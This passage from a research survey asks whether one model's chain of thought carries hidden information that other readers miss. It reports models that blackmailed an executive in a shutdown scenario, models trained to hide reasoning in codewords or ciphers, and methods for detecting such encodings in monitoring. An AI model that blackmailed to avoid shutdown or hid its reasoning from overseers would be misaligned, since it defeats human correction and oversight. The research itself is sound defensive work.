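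This problem rarely arises in English prose. Tokenizers attach each space to the word after it, so a prefix that ends with a complete word and no trailing space also ends at a token boundary. Code is much riskier. With six of the seven tokenizers Xu and colleagues checked, at least half the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token, and mathematical notation may well have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues cut between sentences where they could, and Li and Goyal always did, which should have prevented most such errors.

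The fault can also bias a comparison between readers. If a program cuts the text at one of the provider's token boundaries, the provider starts at a token boundary when it continues its own text, but a receiver with a different tokenizer may have to start mid-token. Any errors this causes would look like a failure to follow the reasoning.

One repair, token healing, deletes the last token of the prefix and only allows continuations that begin with the deleted characters. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 99 per cent in Chinese and 94 per cent in code, but only to 83 per cent in German, presumably because going back one token is not always enough. A second repair, an exact method that accounts for every token sequence consistent with the prefix, reached 100 per cent in all three with roughly one extra pass through the model.

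Re-tokenizing text seldom changes tokens away from the cut. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, converted models' responses to text and back into tokens with the same tokenizer. At most 5.2 per cent of the responses and 0.08 per cent of all tokens changed.

### Templates

Prompt templates can shift scores by larger amounts, and the direction is hard to predict. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that wrapping mathematics questions in a model's own chat template lowered accuracy for all six models tested, usually substantially. *OpenThoughts* (2025) judged two pairs of chain-of-thought tags roughly equal, although OpenThinker-7B scored 41.8 per cent with one pair and 33.6 with the other on a coding benchmark. On MATH500 the scores were closer, at 84.4 and 83.8. The safest control is to test each receiver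 without a prefix, using exactly the same format as when it has one.

Even a model that continues its own text may not get that text back intact. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes this fault in software that runs OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. After each turn, the software sorts the output into fields for reasoning, reply and tool calls, and later rebuilds the turn from those fields. If the model put a control token in the wrong place, the rebuilt turn can contain ordinary characters instead of that token, so the model reads something it did not write. Passing on the original tokens instead of text avoids the problem, but only works between models with the same vocabulary.

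### Recognising foreign text

Some models can tell when text in their own turn is not theirs. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven different wordings. They inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn, and then asked the model whether it had written everything itself.

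Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and had no false positives. When the insertion was in its reasoning, it returned to its usual preference in 49 per cent of cases. In about half of those cases, it did not identify the insertion.

The tested model had written these insertions itself when asked. To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had other models reword them without changing the arguments. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, 5.7 and 22.7 for three Claude models but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. It had little consistent effect on whether any of the eight models followed the inserted argument. A model can therefore notice an unfamiliar style and still follow the text. But the test used questions of taste, and style may matter more in a long proof.

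Recognition can also depend on incidental formatting. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue to who had written the messages, and its verdicts changed when the researchers removed them.

A model can also react differently to its own text without reporting that it recognises the text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model was less uncertain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference in entropy was near zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 for those with about 70 billion. (For scale, the probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the pencil example have an entropy of 0.90.) A base model did not show the effect.

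Lower uncertainty does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. But a model continuing its own text is in a different state from one continuing another model's text, even if the text leaves out no information.

Models still often follow text they didn't write. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on questions where their answers almost always included a particular element. After a hint against that element was inserted into their reasoning, the two Qwen models included it less than 15 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 included it 26 or 44 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of hint.

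### The stated answer

Researchers often test which steps of a chain of thought matter by planting errors in some of them and measuring the loss of accuracy. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that such tests can mostly measure where the text states its answer. On grade-school problems, errors in the last third of a solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points. Those solutions ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", which the planted errors also changed. When Garcia deleted only that line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

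Small models may even ignore correct steps. For example, a text might correctly work out 123 ÷ 3 = 41 bags of pencils but end with "The answer is 38". Given texts like this, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63 to 100 per cent of cases. Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so in 30 per cent and Qwen2.5-32B in about 1 per cent. Answer leakage can make poor reasoning look sufficient, and a wrong last line can have the opposite effect.

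Garcia recommends that such studies measure accuracy from the question alone, record where the text states the answer, and plant errors at every position. On synthetic problems whose solutions never stated the answer, errors in the first third of the text, which identified the quantities that later steps needed, lowered accuracy by 77 points. Models evidently use the steps when there is no answer to copy.

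### Handwritten edits and resampled text

An experimenter who writes an error or hint by hand may produce a sentence the model would never have written at that point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared such edits with resampling. To insert a doubt, for example, they sampled many continuations from the chosen point and kept sentences that expressed doubt, so the inserted sentence was one the model could plausibly have written there.

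Macar and colleagues' main test was a scenario in which an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Models sometimes respond with blackmail. They inserted sentences that raised doubts, ethical concerns or other options. The blackmail rate changed only slightly when these sentences were handwritten, taken from other models or written by the same model in other contexts. Resampled sentences changed it much more, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

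They also classified how the text just after each insertion responded, both in this scenario and on mathematics problems:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
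| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

(In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.)

A model's own sentences from another context did no better than another model's sentences, so a sentence's fit with its context seems to matter more than who wrote it. In mathematics, however, handwritten sentences were the most likely to have an effect and resampled ones the least likely. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context.

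Handwritten and resampled sentences also differ in content. A handwritten doubt tends to be general, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one can respond to the idea just before it, as in "However, that's speculative". This difference may explain some of resampling's advantage. Sentences that an agent composed with access to the model's probabilities still affected the blackmail rate less than resampled ones did, so choosing probable words was not enough to match resampling.

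Deleting a step may not remove its idea, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the idea stays out of the text.

Splicing text between two copies of the same model removes differences in style. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. For 40 questions, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved a growing share of it into a prompt that had no hint. As the share grew, the chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. Text can therefore pass on an influence that no sentence states, even without a hidden code.

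### Crossing the text with the reader

To test for a private encoding, an experimenter can vary the wording and the reader together. The writer and a second model each continue from the original chain of thought and from a paraphrase that keeps every step. The experimenter removes stated answers from both texts and gives each model a format that has worked for it without a prefix. The result of interest is the interaction

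I = (W_original − W_paraphrase) − (O_original − O_paraphrase),

where W is the writer's accuracy and O is the other model's. A constant difference in ability cancels because the formula compares each model with itself. So does a clumsy paraphrase, if it hurts both models equally. The following numbers are invented:

| Invented example | Writer, original | Writer, paraphrase | Other model, original | Other model, paraphrase | Interaction |
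|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 80% | 78% | 65% | 64% | 1 point |
| Privately encoded text | 80% | 60% | 42% | 42% | 20 points |

With n questions in each cell and independent cells, the standard error of the interaction is

√(Σ p(1 − p) / n),

where the sum runs over the four accuracies p. For 1,000 questions per cell, this gives 2.8 points for the ordinary text and 3.0 for the encoded text. An interaction of 20 points is nearly seven standard errors from zero, so chance can hardly explain it.

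An interaction of 1 point is indistinguishable from zero, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −4.5 to 6.5 points, so the test would not rule out a code worth 5 points. An experimenter would need about 2,500 questions per cell for an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a code. Using the same questions in all four cells usually reduces this number, because a question that is hard in one cell tends to be hard in the others.

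### False alarms and missed codes

A large interaction can arise even if the writer's text contains no code. In the encoded example, the other model scores 42 per cent with either text. If it also scores 42 per cent with no text, it may be too weak to follow a difficult but ordinary argument. A paraphrase that garbled one crucial step would then lower the writer's score and leave the other model's unchanged, again giving an interaction of 20 points. The other model should therefore be at least as capable as the writer, and should be shown to score higher with the writer's ordinary reasoning than without it.

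Readers may also differ in how sensitive they are to wording. *CombEval* (2026) compared counting problems written from templates with natural rewordings of the same problems. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash solved noticeably fewer problems in both versions than in either version alone, so some of their correct answers depended on the wording. For GPT-5.5, the drop was only 0.76 per cent. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning could therefore reduce one reader's accuracy more than the other's.

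Familiarity is harder to remove. A paraphrase replaces the writer's own text with foreign text, but the other model reads foreign text either way. The effect that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured could therefore produce an interaction by itself. One check is to run the same test on text from a version of the writer that predates the training that might have produced a code. Another is to have the paraphrase imitate the writer's style. Wang and colleagues found that a model had more trouble detecting insertions modelled on examples of its own responses. But too close an imitation might also copy the code.

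The design can also miss real codes. A writer might encode a number in the order of the cases it lists, and a paraphrase that kept the order would keep the code. The writer might then score 80 per cent on both the original and the paraphrase, and the other model 42 per cent on both. The interaction would be zero, and the gap between the models would look like a difference in ability. To break such a code, the paraphraser would have to rearrange the argument as well as reword it, which makes it harder to preserve the meaning.

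If both models understood the code, perhaps because they had learned from the same data, the invented scores might be 80 and 60 against 70 and 50. The interaction is again zero, and a bad paraphrase appears to have caused the shared loss. Adding a reader from an unrelated model family would help if it had not also learned the code.

In principle, a model could hide information in how it splits words into tokens. Passing on the text as characters would erase that information in all four cells, so the test could not detect it. Dong and Qin's results suggest that the models they examined could hide little this way, because nearly all their tokens were unchanged after being converted to text and back.

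### Who can run these tests

The main closed providers withhold much of the reasoning text that the crossed design requires. Roytburg and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash because their interfaces supply only summaries of the reasoning. A summary is already a paraphrase, so outsiders cannot run the half of the design that uses the original wording. Anthropic's encrypted reasoning blocks do not help, since outsiders cannot read or reword them.

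Experimenters also rarely have control of the prefix. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and hosting service, from 14 developers, by supplying replies that stopped mid-sentence. Only 23 combinations continued the sentence in all three trials. For closed models that did not accept inserted reasoning, the researchers opened an imitation thinking block in the visible reply, which they acknowledge is not equivalent to hidden reasoning.

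The companies hold the raw text and could run the whole design on their own models. Outsiders mostly have to use open-weight models. Many of those in these experiments are small, and the confounds vary with size. Small models are more easily misled by a stated answer, while large ones react more strongly to the difference between their own text and text from another source. An experimenter who finds no familiarity effect in a 2-billion-parameter model still has to control for it in a much larger one.

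## Computation that the text does not record

The crossed design looks for information in a model's wording. A model can also do work that leaves no mark on the wording, and whether this work survives a splice depends on where the model keeps it. Researchers use "hidden state" for at least three things:

- Activations computed from ordinary text. In the pencil problem, a model may work out 123 while it processes "Take away the 45 sold".
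- Work done over filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which are the same for every question.
- Latent vectors, which some experimental models feed back into themselves instead of writing out steps.

When a model rereads a text, it recomputes its activations, including those over any filler dots. Rereading can't recover latent vectors, because they were never written as text.

### Rebuilding a cache from text

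An ordinary transformer computes its key-value cache from the tokens and its weights, and from nothing else. After n tokens the cache is

C = F(θ, x₁, …, xₙ),

where θ stands for the weights. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that randomness enters only when the program picks a token, and that token then stands in the text. If the program deletes the cache and the same model rereads the same tokens, it gets the same cache back, apart from small rounding differences like those that Chordiya found.

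Stopping a model and restarting it from its complete text is therefore no test of hidden computation. However much the model had worked out without writing it down, it works it out again as it reads. (A restart can still fail if the software drops part of the text, such as the reasoning from earlier turns.)

A splice to another model replaces θ, so the receiver may lack the 123 that the provider computed but did not write. Unwritten results can differ between two models given the same text, but not between two runs of one model, so a model cannot hold an unwritten value that θ and the text do not determine.

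### A secret number

Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that the model has not made a choice specific to that conversation. If the model decodes greedily until the user asks for the number, and only then samples at random, repeated games can end in different numbers even though the model was in the same state each time until the user asked.

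The model may still have a fixed preference. If its weights led it to choose 7 every time, it could play a consistent game without writing 7 down. Another model might share that preference, so if a provider and a receiver both name 7, the provider has not necessarily passed any information to the receiver.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, tested 17 models that are now old. They gave each model a conversation in which it had supposedly chosen a number from 1 to 10, then asked 200 times whether the number was 1, 200 times whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has chosen a number and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" should add up to one. Seven models never answered yes, and the others tended to say yes most often to 7. A total near one can also be a coincidence. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 with ten numbers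 to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

The choices that models report can also change during a game. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models choose one of ten numbers and answer another model's yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 per cent of turns, even with greedy decoding. Luo and colleagues describe this as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov objects that the question changes the model's state, so the answer shows which number the model picks when asked, not whether it had already chosen one. The objection seems right, but under either interpretation no stable choice carried over from turn to turn.

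*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a model with only the public transcript can't reliably answer according to a secret that the transcript leaves undetermined. Suppose the letters so far fit both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The right reply depends on which word is the secret, but the transcript is the same either way, so the model gives each reply with the same probability in both cases.

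The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret, so it rules out only secrets that vary between games with identical text. It doesn't exclude a model whose weights always lead it to "cat".

Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game of Hangman after four turns and continued it in several copies. In one copy the model revealed its secret word, and in each of the others it said whether the secret was a particular word, taken from five that fitted the transcript. It passed if it confirmed the revealed word and no other. Four open-weight models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games when they had only the transcript, and in 82 to 98 per cent when the program also kept their private reasoning between turns. In the second condition the model could reread its secret as text, and a receiver given that reasoning could presumably read it too.

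Commercial products can fail in the same way. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows against ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. The host picks a five-digit number without repeated digits and, after each guess, reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. In all five games ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number, but its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. When the guessing program guessed it, ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place.

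Even if ChatGPT had answered consistently, that wouldn't have shown it had a secret number. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated an honest host and a host with no secret. For each reply, the second host randomly picks a number that fits all its earlier answers and responds as if that number were the secret. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host. Another model could take over such a game halfway and do just as well without being given a secret.

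### Gains from filler tokens

Models tested by Wei and colleagues in 2022 did no better when they printed dots before answering, but some newer models benefit. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open-weight models that had no special training to reason in writing. They placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and the point where the model had to answer.

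| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a remembered one | 54% | 72% | – | – |
| Add two remembered numbers | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

One question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, which is 74 + 6. To see where the model holds such numbers, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts internal activations into the tokens they would predict. In DeepSeek V3, the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

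They then tested whether the model used this information. For pairs of questions that required adding the same number to different remembered facts, they copied the cache entries at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. On average, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the second run's predictions, and it became the output in 13 per cent of cases. The dots were identical in both runs, so the copied entries differed from those they replaced only because the model had read a different question before them.

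Filler dots give a model more positions at which to compute, but they don't allow a longer chain of steps. Within one pass, results move only upwards through the layers, and a later token can use an earlier token's results only in layers above the ones that produced them. When a model writes down a number, the number goes back in at the first layer and the next step can use every layer again, whereas a dot carries no result back. This fits what Brauer and colleagues saw in the equations task, where the intermediate values formed in the same order of layers with filler as without it, but were spread over more positions.

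Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. These are six of them:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
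| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

(The arithmetic problems nest five to seven operations, and the multiplication problems use four-digit numbers.)

The gains depend on the model, the task and the filler. Kimi K2.5 gained nothing on arithmetic here, but its accuracy on chains of equations rose from 31 to 46 per cent in Brauer and colleagues' study. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting but did better on multiplication with some of the other 16 fillers. Lists of words such as animals and colours cut the multiplication accuracy of a related model, Qwen3.5-397B, from about 90 per cent to nearly zero, because the model stopped giving short answers.

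A gain from filler also doesn't prove hidden reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3-235B's filler tokens from drawing on any earlier text, including the question. The gain remained on multiplication without worked examples, so it can't have come from work on the particular problem. The cache transplants are better evidence because they show that the entries at the dots held information specific to the question.

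Filler can also help a model follow an instruction that it must work out silently. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. It did so for 33.5 per cent of odd products without filler and 44.5 per cent with it, and its accuracy on even products was the same in both conditions. The model can follow this rule without computing the product, since a product is odd exactly when both factors are. For two harder rules, filler made no significant difference to Opus 4.5.

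Training also did not easily produce hidden work in ordinary text. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on pairs of mathematics problems and penalised it for visibly working on the second problem while reasoning about the first. The model learned to write empty text in the first reasoning block. Replacing that text with a single random token did not lower its accuracy on the second problem, so it evidently wasn't using the block to work ahead.

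### Handing filler to another model

Neither study gave one model's filler to another, but the results suggest what would happen. Suppose DeepSeek V3.2 reads a multiplication problem and counts to 100, and Qwen3-235B then has to answer at once. Qwen3-235B computes its own cache from the problem and the numbers. Judging by the table, it would get about 69 per cent right, compared with 78 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2. Without filler the two models score almost the same, at 70 and 71 per cent, so most of the loss would come from something that only DeepSeek V3.2 can do with those tokens.

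The failure would show only that the answer depended on the writer's abilities as well as its text. The experimenter would still not know what DeepSeek V3.2 had computed. It might have stored partial products, or the filler might have changed how its attention was spread.

If Claude Opus 4.5 took over instead, it would probably get about 82 per cent right. That would look like successful transfer, but DeepSeek V3.2 would have contributed nothing. The experimenter could have typed the numbers from 1 to 100, and Opus 4.5 would have computed the same cache from them. A fixed filler can't carry a message. (A model that varied the number of dots with the answer would be using a private encoding.)

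Finding out what a model computed requires access to its activations. Brauer and colleagues collected the 50 tokens that the logit lens found most strongly across the dots, and asked a second language model, the judge, which numbers or names the first had been processing. The judge's top two guesses contained the intermediate values in 82 to 94 per cent of correctly answered questions. But some of this success came from the judge's own knowledge. In the task with two remembered numbers, the judge still named both of DeepSeek V3's numbers in 39 per cent of cases after the researchers had replaced them with random ones, presumably because the list also contained the names of elements. The method also relies on values that a single word or number can express, and on a model that isn't trying to hide them.

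### Models that reason in vectors

An ordinary model feeds only its chosen token back into its bottom layer. GPT-2 Small's final vector has 768 numbers, but the model chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so the choice passes on at most 16 bits. A latent reasoning model feeds the final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Each latent step can therefore build on the complete result of the one before, which a model can't do when it computes over filler tokens such as dots, because those results don't return to the bottom layer.

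If a program stops a latent reasoning model after its latent steps and passes on only the text, it loses the vectors those steps produced. The text contains the question but none of the reasoning. The same model can't recover the vectors by rereading the text, so it has to run the latent steps again. A model that wasn't trained for latent reasoning can't run them. Restarting a single latent reasoning model from its text is therefore an informative test.

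*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reports a similar test on two designs, Coconut and CODI, each built on both GPT-2 Small and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The models normally take six latent steps, and the researchers made them answer after fewer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answers were almost always the same with no latent steps. On grade-school mathematics, all the models needed at least some latent steps.

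So losing the vectors would do little harm on those puzzles. Coconut and CODI are known partly because they can beat direct-answer models on such puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe traced most of this advantage to training. When they trained one model to answer directly, with written reasoning, and with latent steps, its direct and latent accuracy on the puzzles differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

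Researchers looked for the expected steps of math problems in the latent vectors by listing the ten tokens closest to each vector. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The tokens closest to three of Coconut's vectors were, in order, 30, 40 and 70, which are the two products and their sum.

Across the four models, the search found a complete expected solution in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered problems and in 24 to 36 per cent of the others. It found solutions taken from unrelated problems in only 2 to 8 per cent. For these figures, the search was allowed to take numbers from the question. When it was not, it found a complete solution in at most 17 per cent of correct cases for three of the four models, because their vectors mostly held results and not the numbers used to calculate them.

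One could therefore often put these latent steps back into words and hand them to another model. But the models are tiny by current standards and learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that a model with less grounding in language might reason in vectors that are much harder to decode.

### Passing caches instead of text

If text leaves out some of what a provider computed, an experimenter could pass the provider's cache to the receiver and measure how much the receiver improves. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Latent Space*, a survey of work on internal representations, that models can communicate more efficiently and lose less detail this way than by converting everything into words.

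A receiver can't use a foreign cache directly, since the models may differ in size and number of layers, and the same number means different things in each. Cache-to-Cache, a method from 2025, trains a small network that translates one model's cache and merges it with the other's. The gain from the cache is then

G = accuracy with text and translated cache − accuracy with text alone.

In the pencil problem, suppose the provider has written "Take away the 45 sold. Now divide by 3" and the receiver must answer immediately. If the provider's cache contains 123 and the translation preserves it, the receiver only has to divide, and G should be positive. If the receiver can write out steps before answering, it can do the subtraction itself, and G should fall to nearly zero even though the text and the cache are the same.

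A large G can also occur because the provider is the better model. Its cache is F(θ, x₁, …, xₙ), so it contains whatever the provider's weights can extract from the question, possibly including the final answer. The receiver could then be copying that answer from the cache, even if the text was complete enough for a competent reader.

Training the translator can also raise accuracy, because its added parameters may learn the task. Experimenters could check this by translating caches from unrelated questions, or by training a second translator on caches from another copy of the receiver. If either raises accuracy as much as the provider's cache does, the gain did not come from the provider's unwritten work. A small G is also inconclusive, because the translator may have failed to carry over the number 123.

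Brauer and colleagues' transplants needed no translator because both runs used the same model. They are cleaner evidence that the cache held a particular value, but they can't show whether a different model could have worked out that value from the text.

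## Detecting encodings that only the writing model can read

A private encoding should help the model that wrote it but not other readers. Researchers have built several tests based on this pattern, and they detect models deliberately trained to use a code. A 2025 check of Claude 3.7 Sonnet found no sign of a private encoding. Models are also much worse at reasoning in a concealed code than at passing on a concealed message, though at least one recent model can reason this way under favourable conditions.

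### The separate-models proposal

The idea of using a second model to prevent private codes predates today's reasoning models. *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, an online post, describes a hypothetical agent that plans in an internal representation and has to turn its plans into written notes and back. Because training rewards good planning, the agent has an incentive to pack extra information into notes that look like ordinary English.

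The post proposes training two such agents with different starting weights and different data. Both learn English from human examples, so they should use ordinary English in much the same way. Nothing pushes them towards the same hidden code, so each will probably hide its extra information differently. If each agent has to work from the other's notes, it can still understand the English but can't recover most of the hidden information.

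This stops working if developers keep training the two agents together. Each agent then benefits from understanding everything in the other's notes, and they will eventually settle on a common code. The post proposes saving a copy of each agent at intervals and penalising any wording that either agent's saved copy would have been unlikely to produce. A code could then build up only where both agents happened to hide information in the same way. The post reports no experiments, and it acknowledges that the structure for hiding information would remain in the networks, so the codes might return quickly once this training stopped.

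Models can develop a shared code during training but not during testing, because splicing together the outputs of two trained models changes neither model's weights. Any code they share in the test must be one they already had in common.

### What a change of reader should show

The proposal implies that in a splice, a reader about as capable as the writer should benefit from plain text about as much as the writer does. The writer should benefit more if the text contains a private code.

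Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, turn this prediction into a measurement. (Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks innocent.) They compare how much the text helps each model:

gain = accuracy with the text − accuracy without it

gap = writer's gain − reader's gain

The normalised gap is the gap divided by the writer's gain. It is 0 if both models benefit equally and 1 if only the writer benefits. Both models must answer immediately, without reasoning of their own.

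This measure compares the original text with no text at all, rather than with a paraphrase as the crossed design does, so it can reveal a code that survives paraphrasing.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models they had trained to use codewords while tracking a coin through a series of flips. The model with the most codewords gained 52 percentage points from its own text. A version that knew none of the codewords gained only about 4 points from that text, a normalised gap of 0.92. A version that knew half of them, and so lacked two, gained 37 points, a gap of 0.29. In another pairing the reader also lacked two codewords, but the gap was 0.70, so the number of unknown codewords does not predict how much a reader will miss.

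A reader related to the writer may be able to read part of its code. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and found smaller gaps for readers based on GPT-4.1 than for readers based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that models from one family share habits that help with decoding, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards interfered with it.

A code can also be public, meaning that any capable reader can use it. In one experiment, a model learned to signal a loan decision through the style of its summaries. The untrained base model read those summaries and predicted the decision as accurately as the trained model did, at 88 per cent. The base model was less accurate without the summaries, so its gain from them was about twice as large, and the gap between the trained model's gain and the base model's was negative. In earlier work on a similar task, which Anwar and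 colleagues cite, a model that trained for much longer moved from a public code to a private one.

As in the crossed design, a reader too weak to follow an ordinary argument can make that argument look like a private code. Anwar and colleagues recommend repeating the test with increasingly capable readers. The gap should close once a reader can follow an ordinary argument, unless the text contains a private code.

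Weak readers can also make a code harder to detect. A 3-billion-parameter model gained more from plain solutions than the 14-billion-parameter model that wrote them, because it could do less alone. This effect could hide a small positive gap caused by a code.

Whether a code counts as private also depends on how long the reader thinks. When Anwar and colleagues let readers think for longer about the coin texts, the readers worked out the codewords more often, and the gap shrank. A receiver that has to answer at once may therefore fail on a code it could have broken with more time.

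### Training on paraphrased reasoning

According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic is the only leading AI company to have published tests for encoded reasoning. They credit the method to Fabien Roger, who used it in 2025 to check whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on the exact wording of its chains of thought. It has four steps:

1. Collect 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics problems from an early version of the model.
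2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them.
3. Train one copy of the base model to imitate the originals and another copy to imitate the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on the MATH benchmark.

If the original wording carried hidden reasoning, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse. The two copies scored almost the same. Smaller base models did much worse overall, but which version they had learned from made little difference for them too.

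A more direct test would paraphrase the model's reasoning while it is still working, but in exploratory trials this seemed to disrupt its reasoning. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into tagged blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered accuracy on MATH by 7 per cent. Researchers running a live paraphrase test could easily mistake the effect of such disruption for a sign that paraphrasing had removed an encoding.

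A paraphrase probably removes only part of any code, so the small difference between the copies does not rule one out. Roger estimated an upper limit by assuming that the paraphrases destroyed at least a fifth of whatever the syntax carried. A code would then contribute at most five times the observed loss, or about 7 percentage points, compared with more than 50 points for reasoning as a whole. The estimate also assumes that losing all of a code lowers accuracy five times as much as losing a fifth of it. That need not be true, because a model may lose much of its reasoning before its accuracy falls.

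Anwar and colleagues point out that the test can mislead in either direction. The base model might fail to learn the code from the samples. Both copies would then do equally well even though the original model relied on it. The paraphraser might also drop a real step, which would make its copy do worse even if there was no code. The paraphraser also came from the same company as the writer, so it might have preserved a pattern that the two models shared.

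The experiment never gave the text to an unrelated reader, so even a clear loss would have shown only that the wording mattered. The negative result also covers only an early version of one model, on mathematics problems where concealing anything would have had little benefit.

### Three measurements of a chain of thought

A cheaper approach is to change a model's chain of thought and see how much less likely its original answer becomes. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, make three such changes. They remove the reasoning, paraphrase it, or replace it with reasoning about an unrelated task. The pattern of losses should distinguish between kinds of reasoning:

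| Kind of reasoning | Removed | Paraphrased | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Loss | No loss | Loss |
| Encoded in the wording | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Done in the activations while the model writes irrelevant text | Loss | No loss | No loss |
| Written to justify an answer already chosen | No loss | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

The size of each loss is

S = (L_changed − L_original) / (L_changed + L_original),

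where L is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its original answer. (Liu and colleagues reverse the sign for paraphrases.) If a change lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.1, S is 0.91. But if the probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, S is still 0.83. When a model is almost certain of its answer, a slightly clumsy paraphrase can therefore look nearly as damaging as the loss of the whole argument.

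Liu and colleagues tested the method by training versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think to show each fault on three kinds of puzzle. Each measurement detected the fault it was designed for. The paraphrase signal was strongest early in training and later weakened on one of the puzzles, so a developer who checked only the finished model might have missed it.

These were easy cases, however. The prompt for the encoded version contained the complete codebook, so another model given the same prompt could presumably have read the code too. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can reveal dependence on wording, but it does not test whether a code is private. The version that justified an answer already chosen still had the correct answer in its prompt after the researchers removed its reasoning, so it is unsurprising that it did not need the reasoning.

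Replacing the text can reveal computation that a model does over irrelevant tokens, as some models do over filler dots. It cannot distinguish a private code from ordinary reasoning, because the replacement destroys both.

### A small model's surprise

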